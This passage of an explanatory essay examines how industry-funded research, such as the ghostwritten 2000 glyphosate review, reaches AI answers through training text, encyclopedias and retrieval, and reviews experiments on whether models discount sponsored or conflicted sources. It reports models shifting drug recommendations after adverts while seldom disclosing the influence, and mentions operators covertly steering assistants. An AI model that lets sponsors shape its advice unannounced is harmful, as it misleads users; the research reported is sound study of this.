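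Authors have more freedom in reviews than in trials because they also choose which studies to include. Jørgensen, Maric and colleagues scored 39 statistical reviews of competing drugs on a quality scale from 0 to 7 in *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* (2008). The median score was 2.5 for reviews with industry support and 6 for those with non-profit support or none. Quality checks may therefore detect more of the bias in reviews than in trials, although differences in quality did not explain the gap between industry-funded and other reviews of second-hand smoke or meat.

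### How far the pattern extends

These measurements come from medicine and nutrition, and other fields may differ. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) found in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* that 28% of 58,687 papers on AI language systems had at least one author from industry, rising to more than a third in 2024. They did not test whether those papers reach different conclusions from the others.

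Even within medicine, sponsored trials do not always report significantly more positive results. *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain* (Rufato, Prado and colleagues, 2026) examined 430 trials of drugs for pain after wisdom tooth removal and found no significant link between sponsorship and positive results. The results were positive in 87% of sponsored trials and 78% of unsponsored ones, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it might be because 88% of sponsored trials included a placebo, compared with 58% of unsponsored ones. A modest effect would also be hard to detect because 42% of the trials did not report whether they had a sponsor.

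In early laboratory research, the gap can reverse. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that statins' average effect in animal studies was nearly three times as large without industry funding as with it. Only 15 of the studies had industry funding, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A reversal is plausible, though, because a company loses money if overly optimistic animal studies lead it to spend millions on human trials, while an academic laboratory may find a striking result easier to publish.

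## Routes from industry-funded papers to an AI's answers

AI systems, like busy doctors, learn about much industry-funded research second-hand, through reviews, official guidance and encyclopedia articles. How they use it depends partly on their developers' instructions, some of which are public.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. For factual questions, the company asked for "evidence-based information from reliable sources", with emphasis on the positions with the strongest scientific support. On topics with several perspectives, it asked models to describe the significant ones fairly and give each attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support".

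Experts usually accept claims that the evidence supports, but manufactured consensus can lead them to accept claims that it doesn't. In the late 1990s, lecturers routinely told doctors that pain patients rarely became addicted to opioids, although hardly anyone had studied long-term treatment. OpenAI did not say whether expert acceptance or evidence should count for more in such a case. A model that relied on acceptance would have repeated the lecturers' claim, while one that relied on the studies could have told a patient how few there were.

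The guidance on objectivity doesn't name regulators or professional societies as authorities, so a model may depart from an official position when better evidence contradicts it. But the model still has to decide which sources are reliable, and most people would rank a government health agency among the most reliable. The company also wanted direct answers, without "false neutrality", where no valid opposing perspective exists. That is easy to apply to smoking today, but much harder while an industry is paying to promote an opposing perspective, because the model first has to judge whether that perspective is valid.

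OpenAI also told its models never to steer users towards an agenda of their own, for example by concealing relevant facts or through selective emphasis. The tobacco companies did both. But a model with no agenda can still pass on the selective emphasis in its sources. OpenAI also told its models that instructions in web pages and other retrieved text have no authority. This protects a model against hidden commands, but a misleading review article can distort the model's answers without containing any commands.

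The rule against lying is more useful here because it covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding. A model would break this rule if it cited a review as independent while knowing that company staff had drafted it. If the model doesn't know, it can cite the review without breaking any rule, but the user is still misled.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the guidance around five values, and that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, called the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. Honesty and transparency are among the five values, so the new version still gives a model reason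 to mention what it knows about a paper's origins.

Google also affects AI answers through its search engine, since an assistant may look up web pages before it replies. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), written for the people who rate the quality of its search results, have a section on "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where bad information could damage someone's health, finances or safety. A rater who isn't a toxicologist can hardly check the toxicology on a page about weedkiller. The practical alternatives are to check the site's reputation and whether the page agrees with recognised authorities, much as Goldman's novices do.

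The September 2025 update to Google's search quality rater guidelines added examples for features such as AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above ordinary search results. According to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* (2025), Google said that its guidance to raters had not changed. The guidelines are only indirect evidence of what people see. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reports that Google's John Mueller warned that they are "not a guide for search ranking".

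### Who wrote the glyphosate review

In 2000 *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of the safety of Roundup, a weedkiller based on glyphosate. Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College, signed it with Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. They concluded that under present and expected conditions of use, Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". They disclosed no conflicts of interest. In the acknowledgements they thanked scientists at Monsanto, which made Roundup, for "significant contributions" to the exposure assessments and for many other discussions.

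Monsanto's internal emails came out in 2017, during a lawsuit by people who blamed glyphosate for their non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) quotes an email in which an employee suggested keeping down the cost of a new paper by having Monsanto write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way.

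This is ghostwriting, if the employee's description was accurate. The employee was in a position to know, because the review's acknowledgements list the employee among the people its authors consulted, and the colleague who received the email had also been involved. In other emails, Monsanto staff praised one another for contributing to the manuscript, including by "writing" it. But the description is a passing remark in an informal message and doesn't establish who wrote which passages.

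Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that the company's role "did not rise to the level of authorship" and that the paper disclosed it appropriately. The acknowledgements name Monsanto scientists who provided "scientific support", but a reader would be unlikely to guess from that phrase that they might have drafted much of the text.

### How far the review travelled

A Monsanto employee had hoped that the review would become the standard reference on the safety of Roundup. In Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate*, the historian Naomi Oreskes and Alexander Kaurov, who analyses scientific writing by computer, explain that it came close. They found that it was in the top 0.1% of academic literature on glyphosate by citations, and that the vast majority of the papers that cited it did not mention its questionable origins. Papers published before the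 emails came out in 2017 could hardly have mentioned them, but public bodies including the CDC and Health New Zealand kept citing the review without a caveat afterwards.

Some officials presented the review itself as a reason for confidence. In 2011 the Canadian Forest Service relied on it to answer whether glyphosate causes cancer, adding that such reviews, by highly qualified toxicologists, were "the most credible and reliable sources of information". Relying on reviews is normally good advice for anyone who can't read hundreds of studies, but companies want to write them because people trust them.

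Kaurov and Oreskes then looked at the editing history of Wikipedia's articles on Roundup and glyphosate-based herbicides. Several editors had tried to add a note about who wrote the review, but higher-level editors kept the notes out. Editors who wanted to keep citing the review argued that it had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and had never been retracted. In 2018 another editor asked why anyone was pushing so hard for this source when less controversial and more authoritative ones existed. One commenter described a safety meeting in southern France where a man quoted the review to tell farmers that glyphosate was less dangerous than table salt. This is one anonymous anecdote, but farmers who believed him would have had less reason to wear protective equipment.

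The editors' test was reasonable for volunteers who can't investigate the authorship of every paper. It failed here because the retraction came eight years after the emails. Peer review at this journal was also weak reassurance. According to an analysis cited by Undark, 96% of the journal's papers on tobacco or nicotine from January 2013 to June 2015 had authors with tobacco industry ties, and none of the papers reached negative conclusions. The journal has since changed editors and no longer considers papers supported by tobacco companies.

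### The retraction and its critics

In July 2025 Kaurov and Oreskes published an article arguing that the journal should retract the review, and they later formally requested a retraction. The journal retracted the review that December. A co-editor-in-chief cited concerns about ghostwriting, the methods and the authors' financial independence.

Christopher Borgert, a pharmacologist and consultant who has worked for Monsanto and Bayer, organised an editorial against the retraction. The 66 researchers behind it argue that nobody has shown a scientific weakness serious enough to justify retraction, and that the evidence of ghostwriting is inconclusive. In Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper*, he notes that standards of authorship have changed since 2000. He would expect Monsanto to have sent the authors written summaries of the studies, and he thinks it a stretch to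 suppose that they didn't believe the conclusions themselves. He says people who knew Williams laugh at the idea that anyone could put words in his mouth.

Borgert may be right about Williams, but a scientist can sincerely agree with a text that someone else drafted. Readers would still think three outside experts had chosen which studies to discuss and how to describe them. Borgert conceded that if the email was accurate, the Monsanto staff "probably should have been authors", but he doesn't regard this as ghostwriting because the paper acknowledged them.

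Borgert's best argument is that the European Food Safety Authority looked into the matter and decided its own assessment would stand even if Monsanto had ghostwritten the review. He says that twenty years of later research had produced much the same results, and that the agency's reviewers had understood Monsanto's role. If he is right, the review did little to mislead the agency. His argument doesn't help the bodies that cited the review as independent expertise.

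Borgert also argues that everyone has conflicts of interest, and that academic toxicologists win grants and publications by reporting new harms. There is some truth in this, as the animal studies of statins suggest. But a general pressure to find something new doesn't justify hiding who drafted a particular paper. In their editorial, Borgert's group declares that its members, like all scientists, have many kinds of potential conflicts, from financial to religious. Such a general statement doesn't help readers identify the signatories who have consulted for Monsanto, including Borgert. He says that Monsanto played no part in the editorial. He paid more than $6,400 to make it free to read, and says he hopes Bayer or someone else will cover the fee.

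The journal's co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, told Retraction Watch that it would not reverse the retraction, which he described as fully independent. By June 2026 Borgert had withdrawn the editorial from the first journal that accepted it, and he said another journal had provisionally accepted it.

The publisher Taylor & Francis is investigating two more papers, both supporting the safety of glyphosate. They are a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland and a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim. In the email about signing names, the Monsanto employee had suggested Greim and either Kier or Kirkland as possible signatories. That proposal doesn't show that Monsanto wrote either paper. Kirkland denies any ghostwriting and says he firmly believed in ignoring suggestions from glyphosate's manufacturers. A co-author of the Greim review stands by its integrity. Bayer calls the allegations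 "absurd" and notes that the Greim review openly listed a Monsanto employee as an author.

Kaurov thinks these two papers may have mattered more to regulators than the 2000 review did. The EPA cited both in a 2018 document. Jason MacLean, who is also pressing for their retraction, says regulators used the Greim review to justify reapproving glyphosate. MacLean has a competing interest too, since he has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate.

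### Whether glyphosate causes cancer

The retraction does not settle whether glyphosate causes cancer. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that glyphosate is safe. If they treat the 2000 review as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of safety, their confidence rises to 75%. If they later decide that Monsanto would have produced the same review whether or not glyphosate was safe, the ratio falls to 1 and their confidence should return to 50%. Lowering it to 25% would treat the review as evidence of harm. The studies it summarised still exist, and each needs to be judged separately.

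Official bodies disagree about whether glyphosate causes cancer. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The agency judges whether something can cause cancer, not how large the risk is in ordinary use. In June 2026 the EPA still maintained that glyphosate was unlikely to be a human carcinogen, although a federal appeals court had earlier ordered it to reconsider that conclusion. Its deadline for a new decision was October 2026. The government had begun to dismantle the EPA's research office in July 2025, which left it with less expertise of its own, and an agency with fewer toxicologists has to rely more on published papers.

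Agencies disagree about glyphosate, so an assistant that follows expert consensus has no single position to adopt. It can report the disagreement and explain what each agency has judged. But if it counts the official documents that describe glyphosate as safe, it may count the same review several times.

### Repetition in training text

Language models learn by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. A model is generally more likely to produce a claim the more often it appears in that text and the more ways it is worded. Developers can remove duplicate copies of a document, but this doesn't remove hundreds of papers that each restate one review's conclusion in different words.

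The formula for the effective number of experts gives a rough idea of how misleading this could be. If 1,000 passages repeat a claim and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, they provide as much evidence as about 1.1 independent sources. A model that learned from the raw frequency of the claim would treat it as far better supported than that.

Timing makes the problem worse. The emails became public 17 years after the glyphosate review was published, and the retraction came 25 years after publication, so earlier writing about the review couldn't have mentioned them. A model whose training text ends in the middle of 2025 can't have learned of the retraction from that text, however carefully its developer chose it.

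The review's fame may now partly protect it from misuse. The emails received so much attention that a model could well mention them if asked about Williams, Kroes and Munro by name. It is less likely to do so when a gardener asks whether weedkiller is safe, because the question doesn't mention the review, even though the review influences the answer. Presumably there are also ghostwritten papers on products that nobody has sued over, and the training text would contain no warning about those.

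### Encyclopedias and official summaries

Monsanto's staff contributed to the glyphosate review, which university and consulting scientists signed. Government bodies cited it, and Wikipedia used it as a source. Kaurov and Oreskes note in Undark that Wikipedia is in the training data of many AI models. Each step was ordinary scholarly practice, but it attached the claim to a more trusted name and made its link to Monsanto less direct.

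An assistant that checks only its immediate source for conflicts of interest will miss the company's involvement. The CDC doesn't sell weedkiller, so its page would pass that check. To find the company, the assistant would have to look up the paper the page cites and read its acknowledgements. Until 2017, even that would have found the company credited only with "scientific support".

An AI assistant could also count several official or reference pages as independent sources when they all repeat the same review. It can correct this by tracing the citations, without finding out whether anyone behaved badly.

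### Search, retrieval and retracted work

Many assistants also use retrieval, which means searching for documents when a user asks a question and basing the answer on them. Retrieval can correct out-of-date training, for example by finding a retraction that was missing from the training data. But it also narrows the evidence to a handful of pages. If 90% of the relevant pages repeat a claim without a caveat, and the assistant reads five at random, there is a 59% chance that none of the five contains the caveat. Search engines don't pick pages at random, and one that favours well-known and much-cited sources may favour the pages that a successful sponsored review has already influenced.

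The wording of a search also affects what an assistant finds. A search for the safety of glyphosate will tend to miss the history of the 2000 review, which appears mostly in articles about scientific misconduct. An assistant could run a second search on the authorship and status of each paper its answer depends on. This takes time and money, so it makes more sense for a few influential reviews than for every reference.

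A journal can mark a retracted article, but the hundreds of later papers that relied on it, the Canadian leaflet from 2011 and any copies stored elsewhere remain unchanged. An assistant that checks papers against a database of retractions will avoid citing the article directly but may still repeat its conclusion from one of those documents. To correct for that, it would have to check whether each document's conclusion would stand without the retracted paper. According to Borgert, the European Food Safety Authority did this for its own conclusion and decided that it would still stand.

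An assistant also can't treat every unretracted paper as sound. In November 2025, the 2000 review had the same formal status as any other paper in the journal, although the emails had been public for eight years. The Greim review and the Kier and Kirkland paper have not been retracted, but the publisher is investigating them and their authors deny the allegations. An assistant that cites them could fairly say so. It would be wrong to drop them as if the inquiry had already found against them.

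### Companies' own use of AI

Companies can also use AI directly to shape what people hear. OpenAI let businesses that build products on its models override the default of objectivity. In one of its examples, a business has the model answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about the instruction. A pesticide maker could build a gardening assistant on the same terms. OpenAI did not allow outside customisation to introduce biases or omissions of this kind into ChatGPT itself, but the gardening assistant's customers would have to rely on OpenAI's usage policies, which prohibit some forms of intentional deception.

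AI could also make the work of product-defence consultancies much cheaper. A company could have a language model read every study that links its product to disease and list the weaknesses of each. Most studies have some, so many of the criticisms would be correct. But the list would be misleading if the model read only those studies, because that would automate the double standard that critics found in the 1967 sugar review. The model could improve on a human reviewer if it applied the same standards to studies that found no harm and the company published both sets of results.

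Public consultations are open to a similar tactic. In 2019 the EPA received 283,300 comments on glyphosate in about 12,000 submissions, which suggests that many arrived in bulk. Officials can recognise a form letter and count it as one opinion. If a language model words every letter differently, they can no longer use repeated wording to judge how many people reached their view independently. Campaigners against a product could do this as easily as its manufacturer, and could use the criticism tool too.

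### Replaying the older cases

The answers below come from a thought experiment about a well-informed assistant in the past that followed the expert consensus of its day. They are inferences from what experts then appeared to believe, and nobody has run this test on a real model.

| Question | Year | Likely answer | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does smoking cause lung cancer? | 1960 | The evidence is growing, but experts disagree | Accurate about the experts, and little help to a smoker |
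| Does smoking cause lung cancer? | 1970 | Yes, although the cigarette companies dispute it | Correct |
| Does leaded gasoline endanger the public? | 1960 | No, because ordinary exposure is well below the level that causes illness | Wrong |
| Is sugar bad for the heart? | 1970 | Saturated fat and cholesterol are the main concern | Probably what most experts would have said without the sugar money |
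| Will I become addicted if I take opioids for years for back pain? | 1998 | Probably not, because addiction is rare in patients treated for pain | Far too confident |

The subjects in the table were chosen because companies interfered with them, so the table can't show how often consensus misleads. A fair test would need a random sample of questions, and the experts would probably do better than their critics on most of those.

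An assistant that reported the evidence separately from the level of agreement would have done better in two of the cases, without needing to know the truth. In 1960 it could have said that experts saw no danger from leaded gasoline, but that most of their data came from one industry-funded laboratory. In 1998 it could have said that the best-known evidence on opioids and addiction came from hospital patients and from a group of 38 people, most of them on low doses. It would have had more trouble with sugar in 1970, when it could have compared how the Harvard reviewers treated studies of sugar and of fat but could not have known who paid them.

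## Experiments on whether AI models discount interested sources

AI models often get clues about who stands to gain from a claim, such as a sponsor's name or an "advertisement" label, and researchers have begun to test whether those clues change the models' answers. The most direct test would be to give a model a real industry-funded study with and without its funding statement and compare the model's conclusions. The experiments described here instead used advisers on commission, sponsored videos, colleagues in a workplace chat and drug adverts. A published trial differs from most of these because it contains data that deserve some weight even if the sponsor is biased.

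### Advisers on commission

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tested whether models distinguish advice from information not meant for them. Two players estimated how many more blue dots than yellow ones an image contained. The player with the harder images then saw either the other player's advice or that player's private answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing both roles, shifted their estimates further towards the private answer than towards the advice, as people do. They also shifted less when the two players were competing for a reward. But when the models reasoned step by step first, they usually moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number, whether it was advice or not, while people moved only about a third of the way.

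In a second experiment, ten models judged recommendations about finance, property and medicine. Each recommendation came from one of four characters, who differed in how close they were to the listener, and each character had one of four incentives to make it. Wu and colleagues compared the models' judgments with those of people and with a benchmark from cognitive science that describes how a rational listener would respond. The benchmark assumes that speakers care partly about the listener and partly about themselves:

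speaker's reward = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's gain

Here λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. Speakers usually, but not always, say whatever brings them the higher reward. The listener infers the product's quality from the recommendation by considering how likely this speaker would have been to recommend the product if it were bad.

Suppose that a good product gains the listener one point and a bad one loses a point. A friend with a λ of 0.8 and no commission might recommend 92% of good products and 8% of bad ones, so the friend's recommendation has a likelihood ratio of about 11. A salesperson with a λ of 0.2, who earns a point on every sale, might recommend 95% of good products and 86% of bad ones. That ratio is only about 1.1, so the recommendation is almost worthless. (Both examples set the model's other parameter, which measures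 how consistently speakers pursue their reward, at 3.)

Wu and colleagues asked each model how trustworthy it found each character and how attractive each incentive was, and put those ratings into the benchmark instead of setting the values of λ themselves. Then they checked whether the model's opinions of the recommended options followed the benchmark's predictions.

| Model | Correlation with the rational benchmark | Correlation with human judgments |
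|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| o3-mini | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| o1 | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.326 | 0.643 |

The top four models discounted biased advisers much as people do. The bottom three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 followed the benchmark fairly well when making the decision itself (0.793), but not at all when advising a user (−0.141), which is what an assistant normally does. Three small models not in the table also did poorly. All ten models are now old, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems.

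### Sponsored videos

The scenarios stated each speaker's incentive plainly. To test messier conditions, Wu and colleagues took 300 random sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and gave the transcripts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B. The models rated the product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal.

Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation with the benchmark ranged from −0.011 to 0.190. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so the benchmark explained less than 4% of the variation in the models' ratings of the products. In the simple scenarios, the benchmark explained about 83% of the variation for GPT-4o.

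Wu and colleagues then added a sentence asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product and to pay attention to the channel's intentions and incentives. The correlation rose in all 12 combinations, but never above 0.312, and eight of the increases were statistically significant. The correlation also varied with transcript length. In one condition with the added sentence, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.386 on the shortest quarter of the transcripts and about zero on the longest quarter.

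These correlations could be low even if the adverts did not fool the models. The test measures whether a model's opinion of a product varies with its own ratings of the channel and the deal. A model that gave every advertised product nearly the same cautious rating could score close to zero. Sponsors also paid every channel, so incentives probably varied less than in the scenarios, which alone tends to lower a correlation. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models may have considered how much each channel knew about the product, a factor the benchmark leaves out.

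The finding about length may matter more for science. A journal article is far longer than a sponsorship segment, and its funding statement may be a single line near the end. If models lose track of motives as a text gets longer, they could easily overlook that line.

### Conflicts of interest mentioned in passing

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested how six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, handle sources that disagree. In each trial, the model read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same number, then gave its own estimate. The number was a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. Pradhan and Goley varied who agreed with whom, how the in-house analyst supported the estimate, and whether the chat mentioned a conflict of interest. They ran more than a million trials.

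They measured how far the model followed the analyst with an index:

reliance = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

Suppose the analyst puts customer retention at 75% and the other sources put it at 45%, 48% and 45%, an average of 46%. A model that answers 46% has a reliance of 0, and one that answers 75% has a reliance of 1. An answer of 60% gives a reliance of 14/29, or about 0.48.

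When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding a sound description of methods and valid statistics to a bare claim raised reliance by 0.445. Disclosing a conflict of interest changed it by 0.018. In the retention example, the first effect moves the model's answer by 13 percentage points and the second by half a point. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 0.018 also includes trials in which other sources agreed with the analyst. When the analyst was alone, disclosure changed reliance by 0.056, about an eighth of the effect of the methods and statistics.

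However, many of the disclosures were hard to recognise. In the investment chat, the analyst's disclosure was "Same model I built when I sourced them". To see the conflict, an AI model had to work out that the analyst had brought the company to the firm and might want the deal to succeed. The epidemiologist's disclosures mentioned presenting the forecasting model at a conference, or its early prediction of a previous outbreak, which most readers would take as credentials. Others were clearer, such as an advertising agency's disclosure that it had used its results to argue for doubling its fee.

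Pradhan and Goley pool the disclosures and do not report whose conflict produced the 0.018. The change was an increase in reliance on the analyst, which would be sensible if another source had the conflict and a mistake if the analyst did. They also had a person label 100 randomly chosen records of the models' reasoning, who found only three that noted a conflict of interest, although the analyst's message included a disclosure in about half of the trials. The models therefore gave little weight to hints, but they might respond quite differently to a sentence such as "the manufacturer paid for this trial".

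### Convincing methods and impossible numbers

A model can reasonably trust an analyst more for describing sound methods. To test whether the models also checked the numbers, Pradhan and Goley kept the description but made the statistics impossible. With 2,400 customer accounts and 75% retention, a 95% confidence interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, but the analyst in the altered version reported 74.97% to 75.03%. Across the three settings, adding impossible statistics to the description increased the models' reliance about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

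When reviewing the claim by itself, each of the six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. They were less reliable on the other two flaws, spotting an implausibly high correlation between 20% and 97% of the time, depending on the model, and an impossibly small p-value at most 23% of the time. They also criticised every valid claim under the same instructions, so a complaint was weak evidence of a problem unless it named the right flaw.

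In the chat, the models rarely used this ability. Pradhan and Goley could read the reasoning of five models, which questioned the impossible interval in only 12% to 29% of trials. When they did question it, they still endorsed the analyst about half to three-quarters of the time. In one trial, the analyst put retention at 49% and the others averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that "something seems off" about the interval, but still estimated 52% to 55%.

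Measurements of internal activity in two of the models, Qwen and OLMo, fit this behaviour. Pradhan and Goley could detect from that activity whether a description of methods suited the task, even on a topic they had not used to build the detector. They could also detect impossible statistics when they gave the model only the claim, but did barely better than chance when they gave it the whole chat. The problem apparently starts before a model writes any reasoning, so more reasoning may not fix it.

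Telling the models to evaluate all sources critically made no meaningful difference. Pradhan and Goley then tried a checklist that named the exact kinds of flaw they had planted, with these effects on reliance:

| Model | Impossible statistics, without and with the checklist | Valid statistics, without and with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67, 0.28 | 0.68, 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64, 0.19 | 0.72, 0.42 |
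| GPT-5.4 | 0.48, 0.26 | 0.58, 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39, 0.38 | 0.40, 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24, 0.36 | 0.24, 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.65, 0.70 | 0.71, 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley concluded that such warnings produce "blanket skepticism", because the models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. This is a serious drawback, but the results are more encouraging than that phrase implies, because the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus 4.5 and from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4. The checklist still isn't a practical remedy, since whoever writes it has to know the flaws in advance.

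The models' strong response to a good description of methods matters more for industry-funded science than their trust in invented statistics. Sponsored trials usually pass standard quality checks, so a model that judges trials by their methods sections would give them full credit, without accounting for any unfavourable trials the company never published.

### Drug adverts beside a clinical question

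In November 2026, *The Lancet Digital Health* published a much larger test of commercial influence on medical answers. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York gave 33 cases written by physicians to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models saw each case either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug advert, and the team analysed 258,559 responses (Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*).

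The models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advert and 47.6% of the time with it, so the adverts changed roughly a fifth of the choices that would otherwise have gone to another drug. In four instances, a model went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it.

The Swiss physician Jeannot (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, adds that the models had to choose among four drugs in the main experiment, and that the advert described the product without asking them to recommend it. The effect differed greatly between developers:

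- Google: more than 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models.
- OpenAI: between 3 and 18 points, depending on the model.
- Anthropic: no clear effect on its three most advanced models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

The study tested the model versions available in February 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones. Still, the Claude results show that a model can process an advert without changing its recommendation. The study compared finished products, so it can't show which part of their training caused the difference.

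Users would have had trouble noticing the advert's influence. The models' stated confidence did not change, and their explanations mentioned the advert in only 29.9% of responses, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Jeannot, responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advert's claims, compared with 19.4% in other responses. Some overlap is natural, because a recommendation and an advert for the same drug will both mention its advantages.

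The adverts did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. They mostly changed which of several appropriate treatments the models recommended, so patients would usually still have received good care, perhaps at a higher price. But a company gains most from advertising when rival drugs are nearly interchangeable, because doctors then have little medical reason to prefer another. Shryock notes that the researchers did not examine whether the altered answers affected prescriptions, costs or patients' health. Each conversation contained only one advert and one question, and the study did not cover specialised medical tools.

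A manufacturer will advertise its drug whether or not a rival is better, so the advert's existence is almost no evidence about which drug to choose. A model should ignore the advert unless it contains facts the model didn't already know. By contrast, a sponsored trial should change a model's answer by some amount, and an experiment would have to establish the right amount before it could show that a model had been too trusting.

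### Familiar brands

Marketing may also influence a model through its training text, even when the model is shown no advert. In *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, Wanjek (2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* in which five leading models strongly favoured familiar drug brands over products with the same active ingredient. Their choices often differed from what doctors prescribe, and in a simulation they substantially raised spending on medicines.

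Evidence about the ingredient can't explain a preference between two products that share it. The better-known brand may appear more often in the models' training data. The study measured the effect of a brand's visibility, which depends on how long a drug has been on sale as well as on marketing, so it does not isolate the influence of money.

Wanjek also warns that agreement among several AI systems does not make their advice impartial. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so a patient who gets the same brand name from five assistants may have little more evidence than a patient who asks only one.

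### Official sources and repetition

Models also give more weight to some kinds of sources than to others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They gave each model two tables about the same fictional person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the source labels changed the probability of each answer. Because the facts and the sources were both fictional, the models could not rely on what they had learned about either in training.

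Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

This is a sensible way to treat an unfamiliar source, but it would have favoured the official pages that relied on the glyphosate review. Schuster and colleagues did not test companies or sponsored researchers as sources, so their results do not show how a model would rank a manufacturer.

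When a less credible source's claim appeared more than once, models could come to favour it over a more credible source's claim. A company that places the same message in many documents might benefit from this, even if each document ranks low by itself. Schuster and colleagues used additional training to reduce the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, while the models kept at least 72.5% of their original preferences between sources.

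They also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, and compared the replies with the models' earlier behavior. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the replies showed a stronger preference in the same direction, but in 38 they reversed a significant preference. A developer therefore can't find out how a model treats sources just by asking it. This is also a problem for Wu and colleagues' benchmark, which starts from each model's own ratings of trust. A low score could mean that a model failed to apply its opinion of the speaker, or that the opinion it gave was not the one that guided its answers.

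### When the assistant's own operator has sponsors

In all these experiments, the interested party was someone other than the company running the assistant, but that company may have sponsors too. Jeannot notes that OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it planned to put advertising in ChatGPT.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with 12 models. A user request of about thirty tokens (roughly twenty words) removed the bias towards sponsored products in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful. The paper treats that exception as the case that matters for policy.

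The remedy is easy, but the user has to suspect a bias and know what to ask for. Someone comparing flights or headphones may well ask for a table of the alternatives. Someone with a scientific question might similarly ask for a table of the relevant studies, with the funder and result of each. None of these experiments tested whether that would help, and the assistant could fill in the funders only if the studies had disclosed them.

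## Signals of conflict of interest that an AI could check

The obvious place for an AI assistant to find a study's funders is the paper itself. Most medical articles now end with a funding statement, a declaration of the authors' interests and acknowledgements, and they list each author's employer near the title. A language model can read all of this in seconds, but much of it is incomplete.

Broager, Faltinsen and colleagues (2025), in *Funder and authors' financial conflicts of interest information in trial publications*, checked whether articles on 200 randomised trials of drugs or devices gave the funder's name, the kind of support it provided and its role in the trial. Only 34% gave all three, and 58% did not describe the funder's role in designing, running, analysing or reporting the trial. The team completed the information for 64 of the 133 deficient articles by searching trial registries,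 websites and payment databases, at a median of 13 minutes per trial, and an AI could do much of that work.

The articles did better on the authors' own conflicts, with 90% giving adequate information. But a declaration that covers all the right points can still be false.

Papers in some fields carry no conflict-of-interest declaration. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs leading conferences on AI language systems, doesn't require authors to provide one. An AI could learn from its conference papers that an author works for a technology company, but not that a professor advises one.

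A company can stay out of the funding statement by paying through an organisation with a neutral name, as the tobacco companies did with the Center for Indoor Air Research. Or it can appear only in the acknowledgements, as Monsanto did in the glyphosate review.

### InfluenceMapper

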